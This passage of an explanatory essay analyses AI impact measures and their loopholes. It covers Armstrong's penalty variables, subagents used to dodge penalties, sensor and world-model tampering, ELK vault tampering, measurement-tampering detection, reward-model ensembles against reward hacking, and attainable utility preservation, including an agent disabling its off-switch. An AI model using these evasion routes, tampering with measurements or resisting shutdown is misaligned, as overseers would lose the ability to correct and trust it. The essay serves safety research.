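Another formula might estimate the probability that the two worlds differ. There is a 9% chance of a hurricane only with the sneeze and a 9% chance of one only without it, so the result is 18%. Armstrong warned against this version in the 2012 post. The formula that Arbital's article criticises and an example in Naiff and Goel use the expected distance between outcomes, so chaos can inflate both.

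Paul also offered a simple model of why the AI's estimate barely moves. Suppose a hurricane depends on a million small events, each of which flips the outcome from storm to no storm or back. If even one of the other events is completely random, knowing about the sneeze says nothing about the hurricane. Partial knowledge hardly helps. With only a thousand events, an AI that is 99% sure about each of the other 999 would change its estimate by

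$$(0.99 - 0.01)^{999} \approx 0.000000002$$

This also weakens the worry that an AI would exploit chaos. Arbital's article describes an AI that decides that, since it is moving every molecule in the atmosphere anyway, it may as well send a hurricane somewhere useful. But an AI can only aim a hurricane if it can predict where the hurricane will go, and that prediction changes its estimates. Yudkowsky feared that an AI could officially do nothing while using the radiation from its circuits to influence the world. The same reply applies, as long as the variables include whatever the AI is trying to influence.

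A commenter called Wedrifid then replaced the sneeze with an effect the AI could foresee. The AI knows that its answer will prove a theorem, which will lead to new physics, a new source of energy and great changes in society. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would reveal how much the answer matters. The AI has to minimise its effect on the world, and the story ends with "BOOM!" Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid and gave his own version, in which the answer would predictably lead a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI would do everything it could to reunite them.

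Making a chosen silence look accidental can prevent the explosion, but then nobody gets an answer from the AI. Armstrong accepted this. If a company sold shares to the public just after publishing its AI's first test results, the AI might predict the effect on the Dow Jones average and output nothing. He suggested using less predictable variables, such as the average's volatility.

Paul's one-hour limit does let the answer out, because people read it after the hour ends. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure was then adding any safety, since the safety seemed to come from an AI that cared only about the next hour, could output only a few bits and ran on a computer that its makers then blew up. Paul answered that the penalty still deters the AI from breaking out within the hour to seize its reward. He called this a formal version of staying in the box and was sceptical that Armstrong's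 more general aim was possible.

A penalty based on beliefs might also miss harm to unknown victims. Arbital's article raises the possibility that an AI could release poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Suppose the poison kills a million of the world's 8 billion people. Each person's risk rises by only one in 8,000, so measuring the change for each person separately would barely detect the harm. But the AI can foresee a million extra deaths. Designers could add total deaths to the list of measures, or use total variation distance to compare everyone's fates jointly.

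The AI's beliefs also change as it becomes more capable. If the penalty counts the things an action affects, an AI with a crude model of the world may believe that most actions affect very little. With a better model, it would see that every action slightly affects everything in its future. All its actions would then incur the same maximum penalty, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which action scores highest. Such an AI would behave well in training, but the penalty would no longer restrain it afterwards.

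### A sensor reading or the iron itself

Suppose the designers define their iron variable as the number that a satellite reports. Launching thousands of rockets would normally change that number, but the AI could rewrite the satellite's software to report the baseline number and so avoid any penalty for that variable. If the variable refers to the iron itself, the AI has to leave the iron alone or clean it up to avoid the penalty.

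The objective can refer to the metal only if it picks out iron in the AI's own model of the world. That is hard if designers can't know in advance what the model will look like. One commenter in the 2012 thread noted that if the model can be any computer program, no procedure can detect even a paperclip in every case. The AI may also revise its model, as physicists did when they moved from classical to quantum mechanics. Arbital's article describes an impact measure that is defined by the movement of atoms and returns zero once the AI decides that there are no atoms, only quarks.

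An error of this kind can be worse in a penalty than in a goal. An AI may become useless if its goal no longer refers to anything, but if its penalty drops to zero, it keeps its goal and loses all restraint.

Armstrong's critic said that making an AI care about iron itself would be much of the work of making it care about human preferences. In 2013, a commenter made a similar argument about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The commenter doubted that Armstrong's method was any easier, because the method already assumed that designers could make an AI refer to arbitrary physical data and reason about an idealised version of itself. If designers could do that, the commenter thought, Yudkowsky's proposal didn't seem so hard.

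Armstrong answered that designers would still have to extract people's preferences, combine them, extrapolate them and check for mistakes, and that nobody knew how to do any of this even in principle. His own method required designers only to "solve physics and position".

Both sides seem partly right. Objectives about iron and about human values both need a reliable link to the AI's model of the world, but those about human values also need much more, so Armstrong's task is easier, probably by a lot. But he also accepted that without that link "the whole method fails", and his tolerance for bad definitions doesn't help him build that link.

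### Backups and subagents

An AI may also estimate that it has little impact because something else would do the same work in its place. Arbital's article credits Armstrong with first noticing this. Two AIs share a task, and each will take over all of it if the other stops. Each predicts that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same things. Each therefore estimates its own impact as nearly zero, even if together they seize every factory in the world. An AI working alone might create this situation by building a partner.

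Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. For example, each AI could consider only worlds in which the other is off. The factories then stay free if that AI does nothing, so seizing them carries the full penalty. But AIs designed this way can still have a large effect together. In the paper's asteroid scheme, Alice and Bob each have little impact if the other is off, yet together they deflect an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch, and warn that people stop patching when they can't think of another fault, which may be before the design is safe.

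Designers could also penalise an AI for the later effects of building a backup. But the AI would then be trying to reduce its impact across several tasks, so it might influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

In 2020 Armstrong used helpers to attack a newer family of impact measures. These give the agent an auxiliary goal, which nobody asks it to pursue, and penalise changes in how well it could achieve that goal. The idea is to stop the agent gaining power. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* tests this on a robot in a small grid. The robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button, and its auxiliary goal is to have a robot reach a red one. A reward $d$ turns away is worth $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot starts eight turns from the red button and incurs a penalty if it gets closer:

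$$\max(0, \gamma^d - \gamma^8)$$

The short route to the blue button takes 9 turns but passes right by the red button. The long route takes 28 turns and never comes within eight turns of the red button. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, the reward is worth about 0.63 by the short route and 0.24 by the long one. A heavy penalty makes the robot take the long route.

But the robot can build a second robot, a subagent, and send it by the short route. The subagent passes right by the red button, but the penalty depends on how soon the original robot could bring about the auxiliary goal. That robot is still at home, eight turns away, so there is no penalty. Building the subagent benefits the original robot if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

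This works only if the original robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey an order to step onto the red button, the robot could achieve the auxiliary goal sooner, and the penalty would apply. To count the subagent's abilities as well, designers would first need to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that the robot could use a rolling boulder, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could have decided to do.

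The robot doesn't need a helper. If it could disable its ability to turn, it could go straight past the red button without ever being able to reach it. In general, an agent can evade a penalty on what it is able to do by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's extreme case, the agent shuts itself inside a subagent that promises to obey orders the agent will never give. The subagent can then gather power without raising the agent's penalty.

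Measures that penalise a loss of ability work better, because the agent is still penalised for becoming weaker, even if it has a helper. Armstrong's original list of variables also works if the baseline is a world in which the AI never acts, because iron in the atmosphere counts the same whoever put it there. If designers instead reset the baseline at every step, the AI can build a helper, do nothing from then on and incur no further penalty. Naiff and Goel add that an AI might persuade a person to do the work instead of building a helper.

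### Changing its own estimates

The AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, so it might lower the penalty by altering them. Suppose a takeover has a task score of 1 and an $R$ of 0.5, and $\mu$ is 10. Its total score is −4. If the AI first edits its estimates so that $R$ is zero, the total becomes 1.

If the AI judges the plan by its present estimates, it predicts that the edit will lead to a takeover and gives the whole plan a score of −4. The edit benefits the AI only if the objective refers to whatever number the AI calculates later.

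Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI committed to low impact should aim for its future versions to share the commitment. They don't find this fully reassuring, so they want the AI's probability module defined abstractly. If the penalty refers to "the output of that box over there", the AI can change the penalty by physically changing the box. Even a better definition might leave out something important, such as the program that prepares the module's inputs.

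Naiff and Goel compare an AI's tampering with its world model to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. They think the incentive to tamper with the world model is even stronger, because doing so may free the AI to pursue its goals in the real world as well as give it a better signal. They found little research on the problem.

The examiner from 2013 has a similar weakness. A commenter suggested that the AI might plant evidence to convince the examiner that another project had built a similar AI and that this one had never run. Armstrong replied that nothing physical could damage a theoretical examiner, but he thought the possibility of tricking it was worth considering.

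### What a better definition would cure

Defining iron more exactly would solve almost none of these problems. An AI can hold the true amount of iron steady, or leave a backup to change it, even if the designers defined iron perfectly. Even solving the sensor problem requires changing what the variable refers to, not making the sensor more accurate. So Armstrong seems right that small errors in the individual terms are not the main danger.

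A better definition of the penalty would help more. Subtracting the estimates in the right order deals with unforeseeable chaos. Comparing a list of facts about the world with a baseline in which the AI never acts stops it from using subagents to escape the penalty. Judging every plan by the AI's current estimates removes the reward for changing them, if designers can say exactly what those estimates are.

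Offsetting is harder to rule out by definition, because someone has to specify which effects of a cure people want. The same is true of the foreseeable effects of a useful answer. Enforced stasis depends more on the AI's power than on how the penalty is defined. An AI that can predict and control every variable from the start can keep even a perfectly defined penalty at zero.

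## Does adding more measures close the gaps?

Armstrong expected each measure to have gaps and hoped to cover them by using a great many measures. A harmful plan would have to satisfy millions of crude constraints at once, which he thought would be harder than getting round one careful definition. That is true if different measures miss different plans. In that case, a few dozen could keep even an enormous search from finding a harmful plan that satisfies them all. But a million measures are barely better than ten if they all miss the same plans.

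### The argument over loopholes

Armstrong and Levinstein expect each added variable to make it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that the penalty misses, because the number of possible combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of variables. A thousand yes-or-no variables already allow about $10^{301}$ combinations. But this number can overstate the protection when the variables are related. An AI that controls the heating in a room controls the readings of a thousand thermometers there, even though on paper they allow as many combinations as a thousand unrelated variables.

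A commenter in the 2012 thread was unimpressed that Armstrong wouldn't know where to begin looking for a loophole in his list, and quoted the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare, who said that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. Armstrong replied that, in Bayesian terms, the lack of an obvious flaw must still count in a design's favour.

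He was right, but the evidence can be very weak. Suppose a design has an even chance of containing a loophole, and a reviewer looks for one and finds nothing. If the design is so simple that the reviewer would spot a loophole 95% of the time, the chance that one exists falls from 50% to about 5%. If it has so many parts that the reviewer would spot one only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 47%. The commenter similarly answered that a complicated design with no obvious flaw is a better bet than a complicated design with one, but not necessarily a better one than a simpler design.

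Armstrong and the commenter both thought people could test this. Armstrong suggested giving an AI as many resources as possible and testing it on toy problems. The commenter preferred a test with people, in which one group would write a network of constraints and someone three standard deviations more intelligent would try to get round it. The commenter guessed that each attempt would take a few days and have about a 1% chance of success, so the loophole-seeker should succeed within a year. At three days an attempt, a year allows about 120 attempts, which gives about a 70% chance of at least one success. These numbers are guesses, but they show why one person's failure to find a loophole is weak evidence that an AI that can keep looking would also fail.

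### Twenty measures against a billion plans

Suppose each measure misses half of all bad plans and the measures fail independently, so that knowing one has missed a plan tells you nothing about whether another will. If each of $k$ measures misses a fraction $q$ of bad plans, the fraction that all of them miss is

$$q^k$$

Twenty independent measures that each miss half of all bad plans would together miss about one in a million. That would be reassuring if the AI tried only one plan. But an agent needs only one bad plan that passes every measure, and if it searched a billion bad plans, it would find about 950.

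The designers can cut the expected number of missed bad plans from 950 to about one by adding ten measures, and can offset each further thousandfold increase in the search with another ten. The measures don't have to be good, either. If each one misses 99% of bad plans, a million of them together miss fewer than one in $10^{4000}$. So Armstrong's claim holds easily if the measures are independent.

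Now suppose the measures share a blind spot, a fraction $s$ of bad plans that none of them can detect. The fraction that gets through is then

$$s + (1 - s)q^k$$

The table compares the two cases for a billion bad plans, with a blind spot of 1% and measures that each miss half of the rest.

| Number of measures | Plans that pass if failures are independent | Plans that pass with a 1% blind spot |
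|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 million | 505 million |
| 7 | 7.8 million | 17.7 million |
| 20 | about 950 | about 10 million |
| 30 | about 1 | about 10 million |

From the seventh measure on, most of the plans that pass are in the blind spot, and adding more measures never reduces the miss rate below 1%. An agent that tries bad plans at random would need about a hundred attempts to find one that passes, compared with about a million if there were twenty independent measures.

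Designers could easily overlook a blind spot like this. Each measure misses 50.5% of bad plans, so two independent measures would both miss 25.50%. The true figure is 25.75%, a difference few tests would detect. With all twenty measures, however, the true miss rate is nearly 9,000 times what independence would predict, so testing all of them together is much better. Testers who tried 300 bad plans would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass all twenty. This assumes their plans fall in the blind spot as often as the AI's do, which is doubtful if the gap exists because nobody thought of it.

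The calculation also treats the search as a series of random draws. An AI that knows the measures can design a plan to satisfy them, so even independent measures would restrain it less than the table suggests. On the other hand, a bad plan that passes must also score better than the harmless alternative, and an easy task leaves little room to do so.

Extra measures can also make the AI less useful. If each one rejects 1% of harmless plans, again independently, twenty measures let through 82% of them and a thousand let through about one in 23,000. The AI may still find one that passes, since it can search for harmless plans too. But designers can keep adding measures only if each one very rarely rejects a harmless plan.

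### More cameras in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an especially bad kind of shared blind spot. In its example, an AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good.

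Christiano and colleagues favour adding many independent sensors, such as cameras that film one another, but don't want to depend on them. Even if this works for today's systems, it may fail for an AI with more sophisticated plans, and they want training methods that work in the worst case. They also think it would be dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. They count a human inspector as one more sensor, since the AI might incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

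The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) considers some more sophisticated ways to add measures. In one, the developers install a second set of sensors and never train the AI to predict their readings. Only the human judges see these readings, so they might reveal tampering that the first set missed. But the AI may notice the extra sensors, or work out from the developers' past behaviour where they probably are. It can then predict what a judge would conclude from both sets of readings.

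In the worst case, an AI secretly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with replicas. If someone breaks a replica egg, the machines make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. No sensor or experiment would reveal the replacement.

Developers might instead ask a second AI for an experiment that exposes the tampering. But the experiment could itself tamper with the sensors and produce convincing signs of trouble in a room where nothing was wrong. The developers could try to allow for this by counting steps, assuming that existing tampering takes fewer steps to expose than new tampering takes to carry out. The post gives a formula in which tampering for $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes only 10 to undo, so the test would catch it. But tampering for 2,600 steps takes 250 to undo, which is more than the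 200 needed for a simple attempt in an untouched room. The test would therefore rate the tampered room at least as clean as an untouched one.

The post claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A factory robot isn't going to build replica eggs. But adding sensors wouldn't help against an AI powerful enough to build them, because every sensor gets its information from surroundings that the AI controls.

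*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training an AI to report what it believes. If the training method depends only on the AI's behaviour, developers can't be certain of getting an honest AI, even if all their feedback is correct. The AI may instead learn to give whatever answers the evaluators would mark as true, which during training are the same answers an honest AI would give.

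A new instrument can make a hidden fact observable, which lets developers check the AI's answers about one more fact. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about. The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest AI, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

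### When tampering leaves traces

Using several measures can also help in a way the calculation leaves out. An AI that tries to fake them all may fool only some, and the disagreement between measures is then a warning. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a detector could learn from these partly failed attempts to recognise tampering that fools every measure.

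Their simplest dataset represents the vault with short Python programs. Each starts with a list that contains a diamond, and then a "protector" and a "robber" perform several actions on it. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because the protector has already added a rock that is just as hard and rewritten the functions that report the other two measurements.

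There are three other datasets:

- stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target, whose success an auditor checks on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by going through the transactions
- edited texts in which three features suggest whether some condition was met
- computer programs that may pass all their tests and still be wrong

The researchers split each dataset into a trusted part, with simple examples whose measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where some examples involve tampering. The detector gets no labels showing which examples those are. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

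One of the best techniques starts with a language model trained to predict the measurements. The researchers then train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. They hope it will pick up signs of tampering that are also present when every measurement has been faked. On the diamond programs, this classifier scored 0.93, and a second one, which looks for successes that seem unlike the trusted ones, scored 0.91. The paper inconsistently describes the best techniques as both close to a classifier trained on the true answers and well short of one.

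The first technique also did best on the stories, and it beat the simple baselines on the edited texts. On the computer programs, no technique beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues aren't sure why, but they note that in these last two datasets measurements can disagree without any tampering. An honest programming mistake, for example, often produces code that passes some tests and fails others, which makes disagreement less useful as a warning of tampering.

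The datasets were also fixed in advance, and no AI was trying to evade the detector. An AI that learned to avoid suspicion would stop leaving the half-finished attempts that the detector needs for training. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the AI to tamper somewhere safe. The benchmark shows that several measures can reveal more than their combined score, but not whether they still would under optimisation pressure.

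### Combining reward models

Experiments on reward models do apply that pressure. A chatbot optimised against one reward model tends to exploit that model's errors, so several groups have tried an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty when the models disagree. Taking the lowest is closest to Armstrong's idea, since an answer then has to score well on every model. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement.

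In one set of experiments, the chatbot wrote up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and an ensemble of small reward models, with 44 million parameters each, picked the best. The researchers saw no over-optimisation when they used the lowest score or the penalty for disagreement, but using the average failed when 25% of the training labels were noisy. In other experiments they trained the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning, and there the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for straying from the original chatbot.

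*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a chatbot against one reward model did not improve its score from another trained on the same data. The models' errors therefore differ at least partly, which is why combining them in an ensemble helps. But ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose, because all the models made similar errors.

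The size of the shared blind spot depended on how the researchers made the ensemble. Developers usually make a reward model by pretraining a general language model and then fine-tuning it on human ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalised better if their members were pretrained separately than if they differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than a single reward model.

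Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, so much later work has tried to get the benefits of an ensemble while sharing most of the model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three output layers did about as well as three full models. But its gold model was a larger version of the same language model as the proxies, and would count an error common to that whole family as correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its survey of earlier work, describes a comparison with a different result. Ensembles whose members also had small changes inside the network resisted reward hacking better than those whose members differed only in the output layer. The survey also describes attempts to merge several reward models by averaging their parameters. A merged model takes little compute to run,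 but it gives only one score, so disagreement between models can no longer serve as a warning.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to a reward when estimates of an action's value differ or when simulated human annotators disagree. In small grid worlds, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, and safety violations stayed near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations.

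Random noise is easy to handle because it makes annotators disagree. Singha assumes that the more wrong a reward is, the more the estimates will differ, but one of the paper's own examples shows how this can fail. A cleaning robot is rewarded for visible cleanliness and hides the rubbish instead of throwing it away. If all the annotators can see only the floor, they will agree that the room is clean, and the method will treat the reward as fully reliable. The newer work makes better use of disagreement, but it doesn't solve the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023, because shared errors don't produce disagreement.

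### What makes measures fail independently

Measures are most likely to fail independently if no single action by the AI or mistake by its designers affects many of them. For reward models, this seems to mean pretraining them separately and using feedback from people who see different evidence. For sensors, it means that gaining control of one should not help the AI control another.

Armstrong's list partly closes the gaps because it includes measures that have little to do with each other. A bad definition of air pressure in Dhaka, for example, does not spoil the measure of share prices in Shanghai.

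But the AI calculates every variable's penalty from the same probability estimates, and it compares every variable with the same baseline over the same period. If its estimates of a plan's effects are wrong, they may be wrong for a million variables at once. A penalty that fades with time also fades for all the variables together.

Designers would gain more from a check that works differently from the existing measures. In the earlier example, a new check that catches half the plans in the blind spot would cut the miss rate from 1% to about 0.5%. A billion more measures of the original kind could not do that. For instance, an outside team could estimate each plan's effects with its own model of the world. The team should pretrain that model separately because, judging by the reward-model experiments, a lightly altered copy of the AI would probably make many of the same mistakes.

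## Do the measures have to reflect human values?

Armstrong's list includes measures that nobody especially cares about, such as circus ticket prices. But people would still choose the list, and his examples are things that somebody might bother to record. A stronger form of the idea lets a computer pick the measures at random, so they have no link to what anyone wants. Researchers have tried versions of this in simulated worlds, with some success. Armstrong came to think that the idea can't work in general, because an impact measure needs some account of what matters to people.

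### Penalising changes in what an agent could achieve

The best-known version is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. It tracks what the agent could achieve rather than facts about the world, and Armstrong used subagents to argue against measures of this kind.

The designers give the agent its task and a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal, the agent learns how much reward it could collect if it took a given action now and then did nothing but pursue that goal. Write this amount as $Q_i(s,a)$, where $s$ is the agent's present situation, $a$ is the action and $i$ is the goal. The penalty compares each amount with what the agent could collect if it first took the null action, written $\varnothing$, and adds up the differences:

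$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Rewards for random goals have no natural unit, so Turner and colleagues divide by the total that the agent could collect after the null action:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

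Suppose a robot has to reach a door, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot has three auxiliary goals: to stand at the window, to stand at the sink, and to have the vase on a shelf. Each is worth 1 when achieved, or $0.996^d$ if the robot needs $d$ turns to achieve it. The table gives illustrative values for three first moves.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step round the vase | Walk into the vase |
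|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the window | 5 turns: 0.980 | 4 turns: 0.984 | 6 turns: 0.976 |
| Robot at the sink | 7 turns: 0.972 | 8 turns: 0.968 | 6 turns: 0.976 |
| Vase on the shelf | 10 turns: 0.961 | 9 turns: 0.965 | never: 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.012 | 0.969 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 0.004 | 0.33 |

Turner and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.67 by default. At that weight, the penalty is about 0.003 for an ordinary step and about 0.22 for breaking the vase. If the detour takes four extra steps, it adds about 0.011 in penalties and reduces the reward for reaching the door by about 0.016, because the robot arrives later. Together these are much smaller than the penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot goes round it.

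This calculation doesn't take into account that people like vases. If the third goal had been to have the vase in the sink, the penalty would have been about the same. But if all three goals had been about where the robot stands, the penalty for breaking the vase would have been no larger than for any other step. Turner and colleagues avoid this by making each auxiliary goal a set of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for every possible state of the simulated world, so that every goal depends a little on every object in that world.

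### Why random goals might register harm

The argument for using random goals is that unrelated goals often depend on the same things. Someone who goes hiking will take longer to reach the airport, whatever they want to do there. Breaking a factory machine makes it harder to produce every kind of widget the machine can make. Such damage probably also affects the designers' true objective, which they don't know how to write down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, and the designers can correct its reward later.

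A rough calculation shows why a few goals might be enough. Suppose that pushing a crate into a corner puts half of all possible states permanently out of reach. A random goal's best state is equally likely to be in either half, so each goal has an even chance of losing it. With five independent goals, the chance that at least one loses its best state is 31 in 32. The loss may be small if the best remaining state is nearly as good, but it will rarely be zero. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in the simplest of their test worlds. They reasoned that if goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of them before finding one that resembled a ban on side effects.

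Power matters more than crates for the safety of advanced AI. Money, computers and staying switched on would help an agent with almost anything it might want to do. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves a version of this for a range of simplified environments, where most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. The theorem is usually a reason to worry, because it suggests that an agent with almost any goal would resist correction. But it also suggests that randomly generated goals would be good for detecting when an agent gains power, because an agent that seizes a thousand factories should become better able to achieve most of them.

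The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the robot's ability to achieve goals, because a penalty on losses alone would allow the robot to disable its off-switch. Suppose the designers are about to switch it off. If the robot does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch would increase its ability to achieve nearly all of them.

Timing can make the penalty too small. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every turn the robot stays on, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.996 per turn. The robot's expected total is 250 if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it does nothing now but can still disable the switch on the next turn. The penalty is therefore 1, when it should reflect the whole difference between staying on and being off. Turner and colleagues solve this by simulating several further turns in which the robot does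 nothing. In one simulation it has already disabled the switch and stays on, and in the other it shuts down, so the penalty reflects the full difference of about 250. This solution needs an accurate model of the world.

In his dissertation, Turner offers the method only as a way to reduce an agent's impact and acknowledges that it doesn't reliably prevent power-seeking. A measure based on a random goal can track power and still fail to restrain an agent that gives the power to a helper.

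### Sushi, vases and off-switches

An earlier measure doesn't even need random numbers. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat every possible state of the world as a goal and count them all equally. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with each turn the journey takes, or is 0 if the journey is impossible. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state $s'$:

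$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\left(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\ 0\right)$$

An older approach penalised an agent only for being unable to return to the baseline state. In one of the experiments, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the right, where the box can still be moved, or down into a corner, where it gets stuck. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push, so the older penalty is at its maximum for both, and the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner. Relative reachability uses an average over states, which gives the corner push a larger penalty because it rules out more of them, so the agent pushes the box to the right.

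Krakovna and colleagues also compared three baselines. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led an agent in a sushi restaurant to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, because once someone eats the dish, no state that contains it can be reached. When the baseline was instead the state that would have arisen if the agent had never acted, the agent left the sushi alone. But with the same baseline in another world, where the agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a belt, most versions of the penalty led to another case of offsetting, in which the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to break.

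The third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing for that one turn. Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. With this baseline, relative reachability and a version of attainable utility preservation both did well in all three worlds.

Turner and colleagues then tested the full attainable utility method in five small worlds, drawing 30 random auxiliary goals for each trial. The agent had up to 20 turns and, in most of the worlds, earned 1 point for reaching its destination. Causing the side effect took 2 points off a score that the agent never saw.

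| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids hitting a person | Accepts shutdown | Leaves rescued vase alone | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
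| Attainable utility, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, no simulation of later turns | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every penalised agent avoided wedging the crate and hitting the person, so random goals seem good enough for that. The remaining failures came from the baseline, the decision to ignore gains, or the lack of a simulation. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same design choices as their own method.

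Another of their findings shows how little information the measure can give about an effect. In these worlds, reaching the destination ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal. Completing the job therefore counts as a total loss of ability. The penalty equals the scale, so the agent's reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. Only the task reward makes finishing worthwhile, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

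The stepwise baseline also has problems. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent driving a car might conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give another example. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing breaks the vase, so walking away adds no further penalty and the agent has no incentive to close the door.

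Their proposal returns to the never-acted baseline and rewards the agent for remaining able to do an unknown second task in the same place. Every possible state is equally likely to be the goal of that task. If the world is deterministic, the extra reward when the first task ends is

$$\frac{\beta}{|S|} \sum_i \min\left(\gamma^{n_i}, \gamma^{n'_i}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of turns the agent would need to reach goal $i$, $n'_i$ is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. Because the formula takes the smaller value, the agent gets no credit for making a task easier than it would have been anyway. That removes the reason to take someone's sushi.

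The exact version of the agent caused no side effects in worlds with a vase, a box, or two boxes and two coins. An agent without the extra reward caused one, one and two respectively. The exact version ran out of memory with three boxes, so Krakovna and colleagues also trained a neural network to approximate it. With three boxes, the approximate version averaged about one side effect per episode, while an agent without the extra reward caused three. Including the baseline cut the approximate version's interference with the sushi from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

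Returning to the never-acted baseline also restores the incentive to offset. Krakovna and colleagues would deal with this through the task reward, for example by giving the agent reward for as long as the vase stays intact. They argue that designers can be expected to say what they want done, even if they can't list everything they don't want. This is reasonable, but it means that random or uniform goals are no longer enough, because someone has to tell the agent that the purpose of the task is to keep the vase intact.

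### A single goal in a larger world

These worlds have at most a few dozen states that matter and one or two ways to go wrong. SafeLife, a benchmark built by Wainwright and Eckersley, is much harder. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. Because each cell depends on its neighbours, a small disturbance can spread a long way.

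The agent earns points for adding cells in some places or removing red ones. The grid also has green patterns, which earn the agent nothing and often fall apart if it disturbs them. The agent's side-effect score depends on how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley would regard an explicit training penalty for damaging green cells as cheating, because designers in the real world can't list every side effect in advance.

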